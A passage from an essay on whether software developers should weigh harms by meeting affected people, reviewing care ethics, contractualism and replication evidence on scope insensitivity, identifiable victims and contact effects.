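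Joan Tronto, also a care ethicist, warned in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) that care can become parochial, because people absorbed in looking after someone tend to think the needs they know best are the most important. She proposed treating care as a political matter, in which citizens argue about whose needs go unmet and who is responsible for them. Her warning applies to the proposal that developers overcome moral distance by attending to particular people, because a team can do this sincerely and still not know whom it has left out.

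The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a broader attack in *Against Empathy* (2016), where empathy means feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He argues that it responds poorly to how many people are affected and too readily to people who are attractive or similar to oneself. He wants people to keep their compassion, a concern for others that does not require sharing their pain, and to let reasoning direct it.

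One reply is that people can direct their empathy. Jamil Zaki, another psychologist, argued in 2014 that people often choose when to empathise, so a developer could make the effort to imagine a rejected applicant. That helps with neglected groups, but she would still be imagining one applicant and not 10,000. A second reply draws on Verweij, who rejects sympathy as a basis for sharing out scarce resources but thinks that sometimes acting on it may preserve a sentiment that morality needs. Developers who trained themselves to feel less for the recruiter might end up caring less about everyone. Żuradzki cites some experimental support for this worry. Teaching people about the bias towards identified victims appears to reduce the total they give.

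Verweij's own defence of rescue appeals to solidarity. A mining town that saves its trapped miners at great expense shows its members that it will not abandon them, and he thinks this has value beyond the number of lives saved. But solidarity requires a group, and whether a person belongs to it can depend on how popular he is or how long he has lived there. Verweij therefore rejects solidarity as a basis for rationing health care. A software team that felt solidarity with its regular users could likewise exclude applicants who never use the product.

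### When each person loses very little

Diffuse harms seem easiest for a contractualist to dismiss. Munoz Darde quotes a case of Scanlon's in which equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. He is in extreme pain, while no viewer would miss more than those fifteen minutes, and Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

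Derek Parfit described a different kind of small harm in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each used to cause one victim severe pain by pressing a button a thousand times, each press adding too little pain to notice. Now each torturer presses once, and that press adds the same unnoticeable amount to the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of them would notice if any one torturer had not pressed his button. Parfit thinks all the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself. Shelly Kagan reached a similar verdict in 2011, but he argued that some press must make a difference the victim could report, so every press has a chance of being that one.

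A chatbot that wastes ten seconds of each user's day is like the interrupted match, if nothing else adds to the loss. Falling trust in online sources may be more like the torturers' case. Hundreds of companies could each make a difference too small to mention in an interview, and together leave a person unable to tell which medical advice is genuine. That person would have a complaint that a contractualist would have to take seriously. A developer who asked only whether her own product had noticeably harmed anyone would be reasoning like one of the torturers.

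### Aiding people and putting them at risk

Developers often created the dangers they have to choose between, unlike the official who chooses between one person and a million. For example, the shortlisting rate for older applicants fell after an update that the developers wrote and released.

Most people think a woman may save a drowning friend before a stranger, but far fewer think she may endanger a stranger for her friend's convenience. Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them. If she was right, a friend or rescuer who may choose whom to help may not therefore choose whom to harm. People's preference for those they know may still influence whom they are willing to harm. Żuradzki thinks people are also readier to harm unidentified victims than identified ones, although he says researchers have documented this less well.

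Contractualists have particular trouble with risks to people who get nothing in return. An airline passenger accepts a tiny risk for the sake of the journey. Verweij, following Elizabeth Ashford, points out that nobody can justify the risk this way to a poor person who never flies but might be under a plane when it crashes. If her complaint is weighed by the harm she suffers in a crash, it seems to forbid flying altogether, but if it is discounted by how unlikely that harm was beforehand, it hardly matters. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harm people eventually suffer and the risk they have to live with. Rejected applicants may be in the non-flyer's position, since many of them gain nothing from the ranking software. The developers cannot tell them that the decision was in their own interest, which is what Frick's official told the children.

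Developers can have special obligations to people they have met. If the company promised the recruiter's employer an accessible product, it owes the recruiter one, whether or not any developer has spoken to her. Partiality is easier to defend when a team chooses which of two groups to help with a new feature and neither group will be worse off than before. Even then, Żuradzki would let knowledge of someone's identity matter in personal relations but not in public decisions, and the decisions of a company that ranks half a million people a year seem more like public decisions than personal ones.

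In the recruiting case, the company's own product causes both problems, so the company owes the stricter duty to both the recruiter and the applicants. The developers have to decide which problem to fix first by comparing the harms, not by considering whom they have met. People who add up harms across everyone affected will still disagree with people who compare them one person at a time.

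## Experiments on the number and identity of victims

Developers who mean to compare harms fairly may still pay little attention to how many people are harmed (scope insensitivity) or favour a victim they can picture as a particular person (the identifiable victim effect). Writers often cite the two findings together, but later research has supported scope insensitivity much better than the identifiable victim effect.

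### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence for scope insensitivity comes from a 1993 study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds were at stake, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

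One way to express this is to suppose that the amount people will pay, *W*, rises with the number of victims, *N*, according to some power *e*:

W ∝ Nᵉ

If *e* is 1, doubling the number of victims, *N*, doubles *W*, and if *e* is 0, *N* has no effect on *W*. In the bird study, a hundredfold increase in *N* raised *W* by 10 percent, so *e* was about 0.02.

The three averages are the evidence of a mistake, because they should differ by more than they do if the shoppers cared about birds rather than about making a gesture. No single shopper's answer was irrational, because each saw only one number and nobody can say that $80 is the wrong price for 2,000 birds. Strict proportionality would be an odd standard, since it would commit someone who offered $80 for 2,000 birds to paying $8 million for 200 million.

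Exxon paid for the study after its tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Contingent valuation surveys like this one could be used in court to put a price on dead wildlife, so the company stood to gain if they looked unreliable. Desvousges later wrote that Exxon had no influence on the topics or the conduct of the research, though the team knew its findings might be used in a trial. Critics also objected to the questionnaire. It described the birds as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent or about 2 percent of the population, and a shopper who went by those percentages could reasonably have considered all three losses negligible.

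The bird study is one of many tests of this kind. A survey passes if the group told about the larger benefit offers significantly more. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, two critics of the method, claimed in 1994 that few researchers outside Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's circle had compared separate groups in this way. Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30 such tests.

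That standard is low. If *e* were 0.2, the shoppers would have offered about $200 to save 200,000 birds, and a large enough survey would easily detect the difference from $80. Economists still argue about how much response is enough. A US government panel had listed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope among the faults that would make a survey unreliable, and Desvousges and two co-authors proposed criteria for adequacy in 2012. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) disputed their conclusions. By then, according to the OECD, Hausman was calling the whole method "hopeless".

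A recent brain-scanning study is consistent with the bird findings. UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises* reports that researchers at the University of Sussex scanned British participants as they read 200 headlines about real events that had put between one person and tens of thousands at risk. Brain activity broadly decreased as the number of lives rose. When the same participants tracked risks to their own entries in a cash prize draw, activity increased with the sum at stake. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply find large numbers difficult, although brain activity does not show what someone would decide.

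If developers valued additional victims as little as an *e* of 0.2 implies, they would treat a harm to 10,000 people as only about three times as important as an equally severe harm to 40, even though it affects 250 times as many people.

### One child or eight

Other studies test whether people give more when the victim is a particular person. Jenni and Loewenstein tested features that usually come with identification, such as vividness, certainty and the fact that the harm has already happened. They found clear support only for the effect of the victims' share of the group in danger. People care more when that share is larger, so ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm them more than ten in a country of millions. An identified victim makes up the whole group in danger.

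This proportion effect could favour the blind recruiter even if nobody had met her. If all forty recruiters who depend on screen readers cannot use the ranking page, the fault affects 100 percent of them, whereas the age gap keeps 2 percent of applicants over fifty off a shortlist. A team that thinks in percentages would see the first problem as a total failure and the second as a slight decline.

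Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that proportion was the only factor and tried to isolate the effect of identity. They gave students $10 each in tokens, which half of them then lost by drawing a card. Those who had kept their money could give some to one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. The first group gave $3.42 on average and the second $2.12.

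They then ran an experiment with a real charity. In public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for completing a survey and received a letter asking them to help Habitat for Humanity build a house. The letter described four needy families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one later. Donors never learned which family. They gave an average of $2.93 when the choice had been made and $2.33 when it had not. The difference was only just statistically significant.

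The results depended on whether the victim had already been determined. Vividness cannot explain them, since nobody saw a face or heard a name. This suggests that applicants who have already missed a shortlist because of the update will attract more concern than those who will miss one next year, even though the company can identify neither group.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, added the victims' faces and names. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a drug that would cost 1.5 million shekels in either case. The eight children would either all get the drug or all go without it, so the proportion saved did not vary. The students stated how much they would give.

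| What students knew about the child or children | Average offer for one child (shekels) | Average offer for eight children (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they were sick | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

A picture and a name nearly doubled the offer for a single child but had no effect on the offer for eight children. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the effect is largely limited to individuals, perhaps because people form a coherent impression of one person more easily than of a group. A third study, with 78 students and real money, found average gifts of 6.37 shekels to one pictured child and 3.22 to eight. The averages are noisy, though. The offer for a single child fell from 47 to 26 when the students learned that the child was two years old, which is no good reason to value a child less, and the difference was not statistically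 significant.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the experiment that people cite most often against sympathy as a guide. The researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each and then gave them an appeal for Save the Children. One version gave statistics, such as the three million Zambians facing hunger. The other showed a photograph of one little girl with a short description. Readers of the statistics donated $1.17 on average, and those who saw the girl donated $2.83.

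Half the participants had first read a short lesson about this tendency. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made people more consistent by making them less generous to the girl, which is the result behind Żuradzki's worry about teaching people to distrust their sympathy. In another of the four studies, some people saw the girl and the statistics together. They gave $1.43, compared with $1.14 from people who saw only the statistics and $2.38 from people who saw only the girl.

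If somebody brought both the recruiter's story and the shortlisting figures to a team meeting, the figures might weaken the recruiter's case, but the time she lost may well go to the applicants. They are less likely to be left without help than in the donation experiment, because donors kept whatever they did not give away, and a team cannot keep its unused working hours.

### Larger studies find much less

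Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of only *r* = 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. To see how small this is, suppose that donations have a standard deviation of $2, roughly as they did in Small and colleagues' first study. With two groups of equal size, the difference in average donation is about:

difference ≈ 2 × r × standard deviation

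That makes 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 that separated the girl from the statistics in the original experiment.

Even 20 cents may be an overestimate, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which tends to inflate the average of published results. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed the same data with a method that tries to correct for this. They found signs of publication bias and estimated the effect at *r* = 0.002, which is less than one cent by the formula above. In their analysis, the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

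Replication Index's blog post on the correction method, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, points out that the method averages over several models, one of which assumes that the effect is exactly zero. This lowers the estimate, so a result near zero is not in itself evidence that there is no effect. That is a fair objection to relying on the 0.002, but it does not explain why the most powerful experiments in Lee and Feeley's collection found almost no effect even before any correction. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found *r* = 0.004.

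Two direct attempts to replicate the classic experiments also failed. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists a single attempt to replicate Small and colleagues' work, by Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), which found no sign of an identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* also lists only one attempt to replicate Kogut and Ritov's work, by Majumder and colleagues (2024), which was unsuccessful.

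Majumder and colleagues repeated the Kogut and Ritov study, which had 112 students, using slightly distorted versions of the original photographs. They analysed answers from 1,835 Americans. People imagined that they had just earned $5 and decided how much to give to one sick child or to eight. They offered about $3 on average in every condition. Neither the number of children nor a name and picture made a clear difference, and combining the two, which had mattered so much in Jerusalem, made no difference. People did offer less when the children had Russian names, which concerns foreign victims more than identified ones.

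A defender of the original findings could object that both replications used hypothetical money, whereas Small and colleagues and Small and Loewenstein let participants keep real money. The $5 limit may also have hidden an effect, since more than a third of participants in one of Majumder and colleagues' conditions offered the full amount and might have offered more. Maier and colleagues accept the point about hypothetical money and call for large replications with real donations.

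Field evidence makes that reply less promising. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a July 2026 working paper in which René Bekkers and colleagues checked which findings about giving survive independent tests. About 60 percent of replications agreed with the original study. The identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) had already found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

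Some positive results remain. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood donated more to identified victims, but people in a good mood did not. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a set of studies from 2024, may explain why the effect seems so plausible. Pictures and descriptions of a child made participants feel more but mostly did not make them willing to give more, and in one study they reduced the amount participants offered. People who have been moved by a photograph could easily assume that it also made them give more.

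Together, the large studies suggest that the average effect of a name and a photograph on giving is close to zero, though there may be a real effect in special circumstances that nobody has yet identified. FORRT's *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* lists no attempt to repeat Maier and colleagues' experiment.

### Does help fall as the numbers rise?

Compassion fade is the claim that larger groups get less help than a single person, which is a stronger claim than scope insensitivity. The main evidence for it is *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues of 41 studies and 13,259 people. It found that both the intention to help and actual help decline as the number of victims grows.

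Butts and colleagues found no significant effect of group size on concern for the victims, which does not support the usual explanation that sympathy declines as the number of victims grows. Participants did expect to feel less good about helping a large group, and they thought their help would achieve less. Engineers could plausibly react the same way. A developer who repairs the ranking page can watch the recruiter use it, while one who closes the age gap sees a figure rise from 18 percent to 20.

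Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne argue instead, in *Escaping Affect*, that people hold back their feelings for groups because they expect those feelings to be a burden. Students in a preliminary study thought it would cost more to help eight children in Darfur than one. In the first main experiment, 120 students read about one child or eight, and some were also told that they would later be asked for a donation. Those who read about eight reported less compassion than those who read about one, but only if they expected the request. In two further experiments, the same decline appeared among people who were good at controlling their emotions and among people whom the researchers had told to suppress them.

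The first experiment's result did not replicate. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request for money. The team included Paul Slovic, whose earlier work did much to popularise the idea that compassion collapses. If the original explanation were right, it would matter a good deal for software teams, since a developer who knows that a fix will take six months has a motive not to dwell on the people who need it.

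Hagman and colleagues also found a weakness in the design. Nearly 59 percent of the people who were told nothing about a donation expected to be asked for one anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering children often come with such a request. The study therefore does not refute Cameron and Payne's theory, and it did not repeat their other two experiments, but it does remove the result that researchers had most often cited in the theory's favour.

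Evidence from real giving is mixed. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, examined donations on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe and concluded that they contradict compassion fade. According to a summary of this work by ERNOP (2025), a European network of philanthropy researchers, a photograph of one beneficiary may raise more when donors see a single request, but a photograph of five or six people may raise more when donors compare several campaigns. In an earlier experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people who considered one request gave more to a single identified child than to a group, while people who saw both requests gave similar amounts to each.

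A software team judges problems both one at a time and side by side. When somebody starts on the recruiter's complaint as soon as it arrives, nobody has compared it with anything. When the team ranks its whole backlog once a month, it compares the two problems. These findings suggest that any advantage for a single victim would be greater in the first case. They do not suggest that the monthly ranking would weigh problems in proportion to the number of people harmed, because even side by side, one child and several received "similar amounts".

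### What is left of the argument against contact

The large replications undermine the claim that people favour identified victims. The argument against contact usually depends on that claim, because it holds that a team that meets the recruiter will favour her as an identified victim and neglect the 10,000 applicants it cannot identify.

Maier and colleagues suggest instead that participants who give the same amount to one pictured girl as to millions of hungry people are ignoring the number in need, rather than being unusually generous to the girl. Majumder and colleagues make a similar observation about their own null result, since eight dying children should presumably move people more than one.

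Indifference to numbers could seriously harm the applicants. A team that ignored numbers altogether would compare one recruiter's loss with one applicant's. If being shut out of the ranking page is 50 times as bad for a recruiter as missing one shortlist is for an applicant, the team would give the recruiters' problem 50 times the priority, even though the applicants suffer five times as much harm in total.

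The team would make the same choice if it had never met the recruiter and had read about both problems in reports. So indifference to the number of victims supports only half of the objection to contact-based ethics. It gives a reason to expect that developers will underweight harms spread over many people, but not that those who rely on contact will do so more than others.

Contact with stakeholders could still make things worse by determining which harms a team hears about. If the team gives little weight to the number of victims, the people it hears from have a large advantage over those it doesn't, and interviews let it hear from the people it can find.

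Some evidence suggests that changing the question helps. In "unit asking", a fundraiser first asks what a donor would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group. Having settled on an amount for one child, the donor finds it awkward to offer the same for twenty. In the 2024 studies of identifiability, unit asking raised people's offers in every study that measured its effect on giving, and Lake lists it among the techniques that survived replication. Chung tested another possible remedy, presenting distant victims vividly.

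### From five dollars to a backlog

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public deciding what to do with a few dollars. An engineering team differs from them in some ways that would strengthen the effects and others that would weaken them.

Donation size is a poor model of an engineering decision. Participants could give only from a $5 fee, so anyone willing to give more than 63 cents to one child could not have given eight times as much to eight children. Developers also seldom choose how much to spend on a harm. The code largely determines how long a repair will take, and the team decides what to repair first. An experiment in which people ranked several harms would be closer to developers' work, and the results on joint comparison suggest that it might show less favouritism towards individuals.

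Donors also had nothing to do with the famine or the illness. The developers of the ranking software caused the age gap, and guilt or fear of a lawsuit might make them take 10,000 applicants more seriously than a stranger would. Professional habits may also help. Many teams ask how many users a fault affects before they assign it a priority, so they see the number even if it doesn't move them. However, a team that overlooks scale can repeat the mistake in every release, while a donor who overlooks the scale of a famine misdirects a few dollars.

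Experts can also judge an individual's case differently from a group's. Kogut and Ritov cite a 1990 study in which Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky asked physicians about treatment for either one patient or a group of comparable patients. The physicians were more likely to order an additional test when they considered an individual. They seemed to give more weight to personal concerns in that case, and more to general effectiveness when they considered the group. But an extra test may be good medicine for an individual patient, and doctors have duties to their own patients that a software company does not obviously have to the users it happens to interview.

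None of the donors met anyone, either. Unlike a child in Mali shown in a photograph, the recruiter can answer questions and write the next month to follow up. The finding that names and pictures did not change what people gave is therefore only weak evidence about how half an hour with her would affect a developer.

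## Experiments on meeting the people one's work affects

*Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments on what happens when employees meet the people their work serves. Some jobs keep the two apart, and the paper gives the example of engineers who design cars but rarely meet the people who drive them. All three experiments measure effort, so they can show whether contact makes people work harder for those they meet, but not whether anyone else loses as a result, which the objection to contact-based ethics also requires.

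### Ten minutes with a scholarship student

The first experiment took place at a university fundraising organisation, where 39 paid callers asked former students for donations by phone. A significant part of the money funded scholarships, but the callers had no chance to meet the students who received them.

A manager took 17 of the callers into a break room in small groups. They spent five minutes reading a letter from a student about how his scholarship had changed his life, then five minutes asking him about his classes and plans. Twelve other callers read the same letter and discussed it among themselves. The remaining ten worked as usual. The researchers compared a week of calls from two weeks before the sessions with a week of calls from a month after them.

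| Group | Average minutes on the phone, before and after | Average donations raised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108, then 261 | $186, then $503 |
| Only read his letter | 143, then 147 | $252, then $254 |
| Neither | 120, then 179 | $232, then $261 |

The letter group matters most because its members had the same facts and the same attention from the manager. If the result is right, a developer who reads a summary of somebody else's interview may get little of the motivation the interviewer got.

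These results call for caution. A caller's group depended partly on whether her shift coincided with the student's visits. The before-and-after test of phone time in the letter group covered only eight people. Callers who had no session also increased their phone time by about half, and a month later the difference in phone time between them and the callers who had met the student was not statistically significant, though the result for donations was clearer.

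The effect was also very large for a ten-minute meeting, at about one standard deviation for both phone time and donations. With 17 people in one group and 22 in the other two combined, a difference below about 0.65 standard deviations would not have reached significance. So if the true effect is moderate, a significant result from an experiment of this size will exaggerate it.

Practitioners' intuition is a poor substitute for larger trials. In *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?*, researchers randomly chose which of 500,000 new donors would get a thank-you call. Fundraising professionals predicted that the calls would raise donor retention by 80 percent, but the calls had no effect. The trial measured the behaviour of donors, not callers, so it does not contradict Grant and colleagues, but it shows that personal contact can seem effective to professionals when it isn't.

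Two laboratory experiments examined why a meeting might increase effort. Thirty students edited job application letters by "Eric", who was really the researchers' accomplice. Those who had chatted with him for four minutes about sport, housing and the weather worked for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 for those who had never seen him. The first group seemed to work longer because they felt more strongly that they were helping him.

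In the other experiment, with 122 students, Eric waited at the door without speaking or smiling. Half the students read that he needed a job to pay his rent and stay at university, and the other half read that he wanted extra spending money. The effect of seeing him depended on how serious his need was. This is mildly reassuring about contact, because it suggests that people do not work harder for just anyone they have seen.

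Eric and the scholarship student were pleasant, and the manager rated the student's politeness seven out of seven. But the blind recruiter would be telling the developers that their product had shut her out of her job. Grant and colleagues limited their main hypothesis to respectful contact because earlier research had linked hostile encounters with patients, pupils and customers to stress and exhaustion. A developer who meets angry people every week could end up with less energy for everyone.

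### Nurses and radiologists

Nicola Bellé, a researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, ran a field experiment in which 90 nurses assembled surgical kits for an international cooperation project. According to the university, nurses who met beneficiaries of the work were more persistent, productive and vigilant. The study, published in *Public Administration Review* in 2013, supports Grant and colleagues' general idea, but the task and the staff were too different for it to count as a replication. The finding on vigilance is especially relevant to software, where an extra hour of careless work may do more harm than good.

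The benefit of contact may depend on how an employer rewards people. Belle (2015), in *Performance-Related Pay and the Crowding Out of Motivation in the Public Sector*, randomly assigned nurses at an Italian local health authority to different pay arrangements. Performance pay improved their work more when it was secret than when it was disclosed, and the difference was larger among nurses who had met a beneficiary. Contact may therefore have different effects in a company that publicly rewards its developers for releasing features quickly.

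A better-known study concerns radiologists, who often interpret scans of people they have never seen. In *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) added photographs to the files of 267 patients. All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy. Three months later, the radiologists reread 30 of the scans without the photographs. These scans contained incidental findings, abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, and in 80 percent of cases the radiologists no longer reported them.

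The choice of scans could have produced this large apparent benefit. Suppose a radiologist reports a certain kind of minor abnormality on one reading in five, whether or not there is a photograph. If researchers select only scans where the first reading reported it, the second reading will miss it 80 percent of the time. Ruling this out would require a control group of radiologists who read similar scans twice without photographs. The Daily Herald's *Should the radiologist see your face, too?* mentions such a group, but neither the conference abstract nor the press release does.

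The published figures also vary. The Radiological Society of North America's press release, *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), gives 318 patients and 81 repeated scans, and includes a note that its data may differ from the abstract. Turner presented the work at the society's conference but had not submitted it to a journal when the Daily Herald reported on it. Other radiologists told the newspaper that the effect might fade once the photographs lost their novelty. Doctors also worried that seeing a face could introduce bias. One article described a black girl with a persistent cough whose cystic fibrosis went undiagnosed until she was eight, when a radiologist who had never met her recognised it from an X-ray.

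A later study of many more patients is harder to interpret. *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (*Journal of the American College of Radiology*, 2024) examined head and neck scans from one health system. According to Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient's photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?*, the study covered nearly 61,000 reports, about 18 percent of them for patients with a photograph in their record. Reports for patients with a photograph had 15 percent lower odds of recommending further scans. If about 7.6 percent of reports without a photograph recommended further scans, that would mean about 6.5 percent of those with one did.

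Nobody knows whether this was good for patients. Radiologists who saw a face might have spared people needless scans or left them without scans they needed. The photographs also were not assigned at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not capture.

### Who pays for the extra effort

One argument for contact, drawn from the fundraising experiment, is that meeting one person can also help others in the same position whom nobody has met. The callers met one student, but the money they raised afterwards was not reserved for him. If meeting the recruiter had the same effect, the developers might repair the ranking page for all forty recruiters who depend on screen readers.

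The experiment cannot show whether anyone was worse off because the callers spent an extra two and a half hours on the phone. Calling was their only job, so the extra time may have come out of idle time, whereas developers have a backlog, and extra time on one task can delay another.

*Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) distinguishes four motives for helping by their ultimate goals. Egoism aims at one's own welfare, altruism at the welfare of particular other people, collectivism at the welfare of a group, and principlism at upholding a moral principle. A caller who raises more money may be acting on any of them. The motives can lead to different actions when a particular person's interests conflict with fairness or with the good of a group.

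*Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) reports two experiments in which empathy for one person conflicted with fairness to others. In one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list. The researchers told some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and others to stay objective. All of them could then move her into the group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings moved her, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective.

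In the other experiment, people who favoured the person they felt for agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. They had noticed and understood the competing claim but still gave it less weight.

Batson and his colleagues also ran experiments on the common good that year, in which participants could give resources to individuals or to a group as a whole. People who felt empathy for one member gave more to that member and less to the group. A team dividing up its hours faces a similar choice, although the participants were strangers making a single decision, and nobody would hold them responsible for it later.

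These experiments are the most direct evidence that feeling for one person can leave others worse off, but they are small. The experiment with Sheri had about 30 people in each group, and the children she displaced were fictional. Participants only heard Sheri on a recording, so the experiment tested the effect of empathy rather than of meeting someone, and a meeting may not arouse empathy.

People who profit from a harm also show the donors' indifference to the number of victims. Meir Barneron, Shoham Choshen-Hillel and Ilan Yaniv studied decisions that benefit the decision-maker but impose losses on a group. They expected empathy to make people consider how much each victim loses but not how many victims there are, and their studies largely confirmed this.

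### What instructions to empathise actually change

A meta-analysis suggests an alternative to reading Batson's results as evidence that trying to empathise makes people less fair. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) pooled 177 results from 85 papers that used instructions like those in the Sheri experiment. They looked at empathic concern, which Batson defines in his National Humanities Center essay *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness.

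The usual experiment compares people told to imagine a victim's feelings with people told to stay objective. The first group reports more concern, by 0.68 standard deviations on average. This comparison alone cannot show which instruction made the difference, so McAuliffe and colleagues also examined studies with a third group that received neither instruction.

| Comparison | Difference in reported concern (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
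|---|---|---|
| Imagining the victim's feelings against no instruction | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| No instruction against staying objective | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagining the victim's feelings against staying objective | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |

Telling people to imagine how a victim felt barely increased the empathy they felt anyway, while telling them to stay objective reduced it. In the Sheri experiment, listeners given no instructions might therefore have moved her up the list nearly as often as those told to empathise. If so, developers who simply listen to the recruiter risk favouring her, and trying to stay detached might reduce that risk.

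The finding also counts against the hope, which Jamil Zaki's work encourages, that developers can correct their sympathies by trying to imagine a rejected applicant. Once people have heard about a victim, trying to imagine the victim's experience seems to add little. The meta-analysis does not show what happens when people imagine someone they have heard nothing about.

The third comparison is the least reliable. Of its 107 results, 84 percent were statistically significant, a higher share than studies of that size should produce, which is a sign of publication bias. The estimated effect ranged from 0.05 to 0.68 depending on the correction method. McAuliffe and colleagues think the true effect is probably of medium size. They infer this from the other comparisons, whose estimates varied much less between methods.

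All of these figures measure what people said they felt, not whether they helped the victim or took help away from someone else to do so. Participants mostly read about the victim or listened to a recording, and fewer saw film or photographs. Hearing the victim seemed to widen the gap between imagining and staying objective, but that result weakened when the researchers left out studies with incomplete data. A live meeting could arouse stronger feelings than any of these formats.

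### Whether goodwill spreads

Contact would do less harm to distant victims if it made developers care more about people in general. The largest body of relevant research concerns prejudice between social groups. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled more than 500 studies and found that people who have contact with members of another group are usually less prejudiced against them, and typically against the rest of that group too. Many of the studies could not establish that contact reduced prejudice, since tolerant people may seek out more contact.

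Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the stronger evidence in 2019. They found only 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its results at least a day later. Contact usually reduced prejudice in these studies too, but the effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were substantially weaker.

Changes in behaviour may also mostly be limited to the setting in which people met. Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers in Iraq to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later. They were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in a mainly Muslim city or attend a mixed social event.

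In the ranking software example, the effect of meeting the blind recruiter would spread more easily to other blind recruiters than to the applicants over fifty, who belong to a different group. The developers may also have no prejudice against these applicants to overcome. Some researchers report a "secondary transfer effect", in which contact with one group improves attitudes towards another that people have not met, but much of that evidence comes from surveys. A developer with warm feelings towards older people would still have to find out that the update had harmed them.

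Empathy may be a weaker motive for helping outsiders. Stefan Stürmer, Mark Snyder and Allen Omoto followed 166 AIDS volunteers and found that empathy predicted helping more strongly when the person in need belonged to the volunteer's own group. Liking the person mattered more when that person was an outsider. A developer may therefore do more to help the recruiter, if she is easy to like, than to help a rejected applicant who is abrupt or hard to understand.

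### What an experiment on developers would need

None of these experiments involved software developers, but researchers could adapt the fundraising design to study them. Some teams would meet a person harmed by their product, others would read the same facts in a letter, and the rest would do neither. Every team's backlog would contain several faults that take the same amount of work to fix. Two of these faults would have harmed people the researchers could invite to a meeting, and each team in the first group would meet someone harmed by one of the two, chosen at random. The random choice would separate the effect of the meeting from the importance of the fault.

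Another fault would harm statistical victims and show up only in the company's records. Some teams would get a report about it, to test how much weight developers give a distant harm. Other teams would have to find the fault themselves, to test whether developers notice such a harm at all.

The researchers would record how each team spent all its hours over the following month. If teams that had met somebody spent more time on the fault that affected her and less on the fault they knew only from records, contact would have taken time away from the people in those records. If the extra time came from meetings about the colour of a button, it would not have. Letting half the teams ask for extra staff would show whether contact can increase the budget for repairs or only change how it is divided.

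Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one with the callers. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

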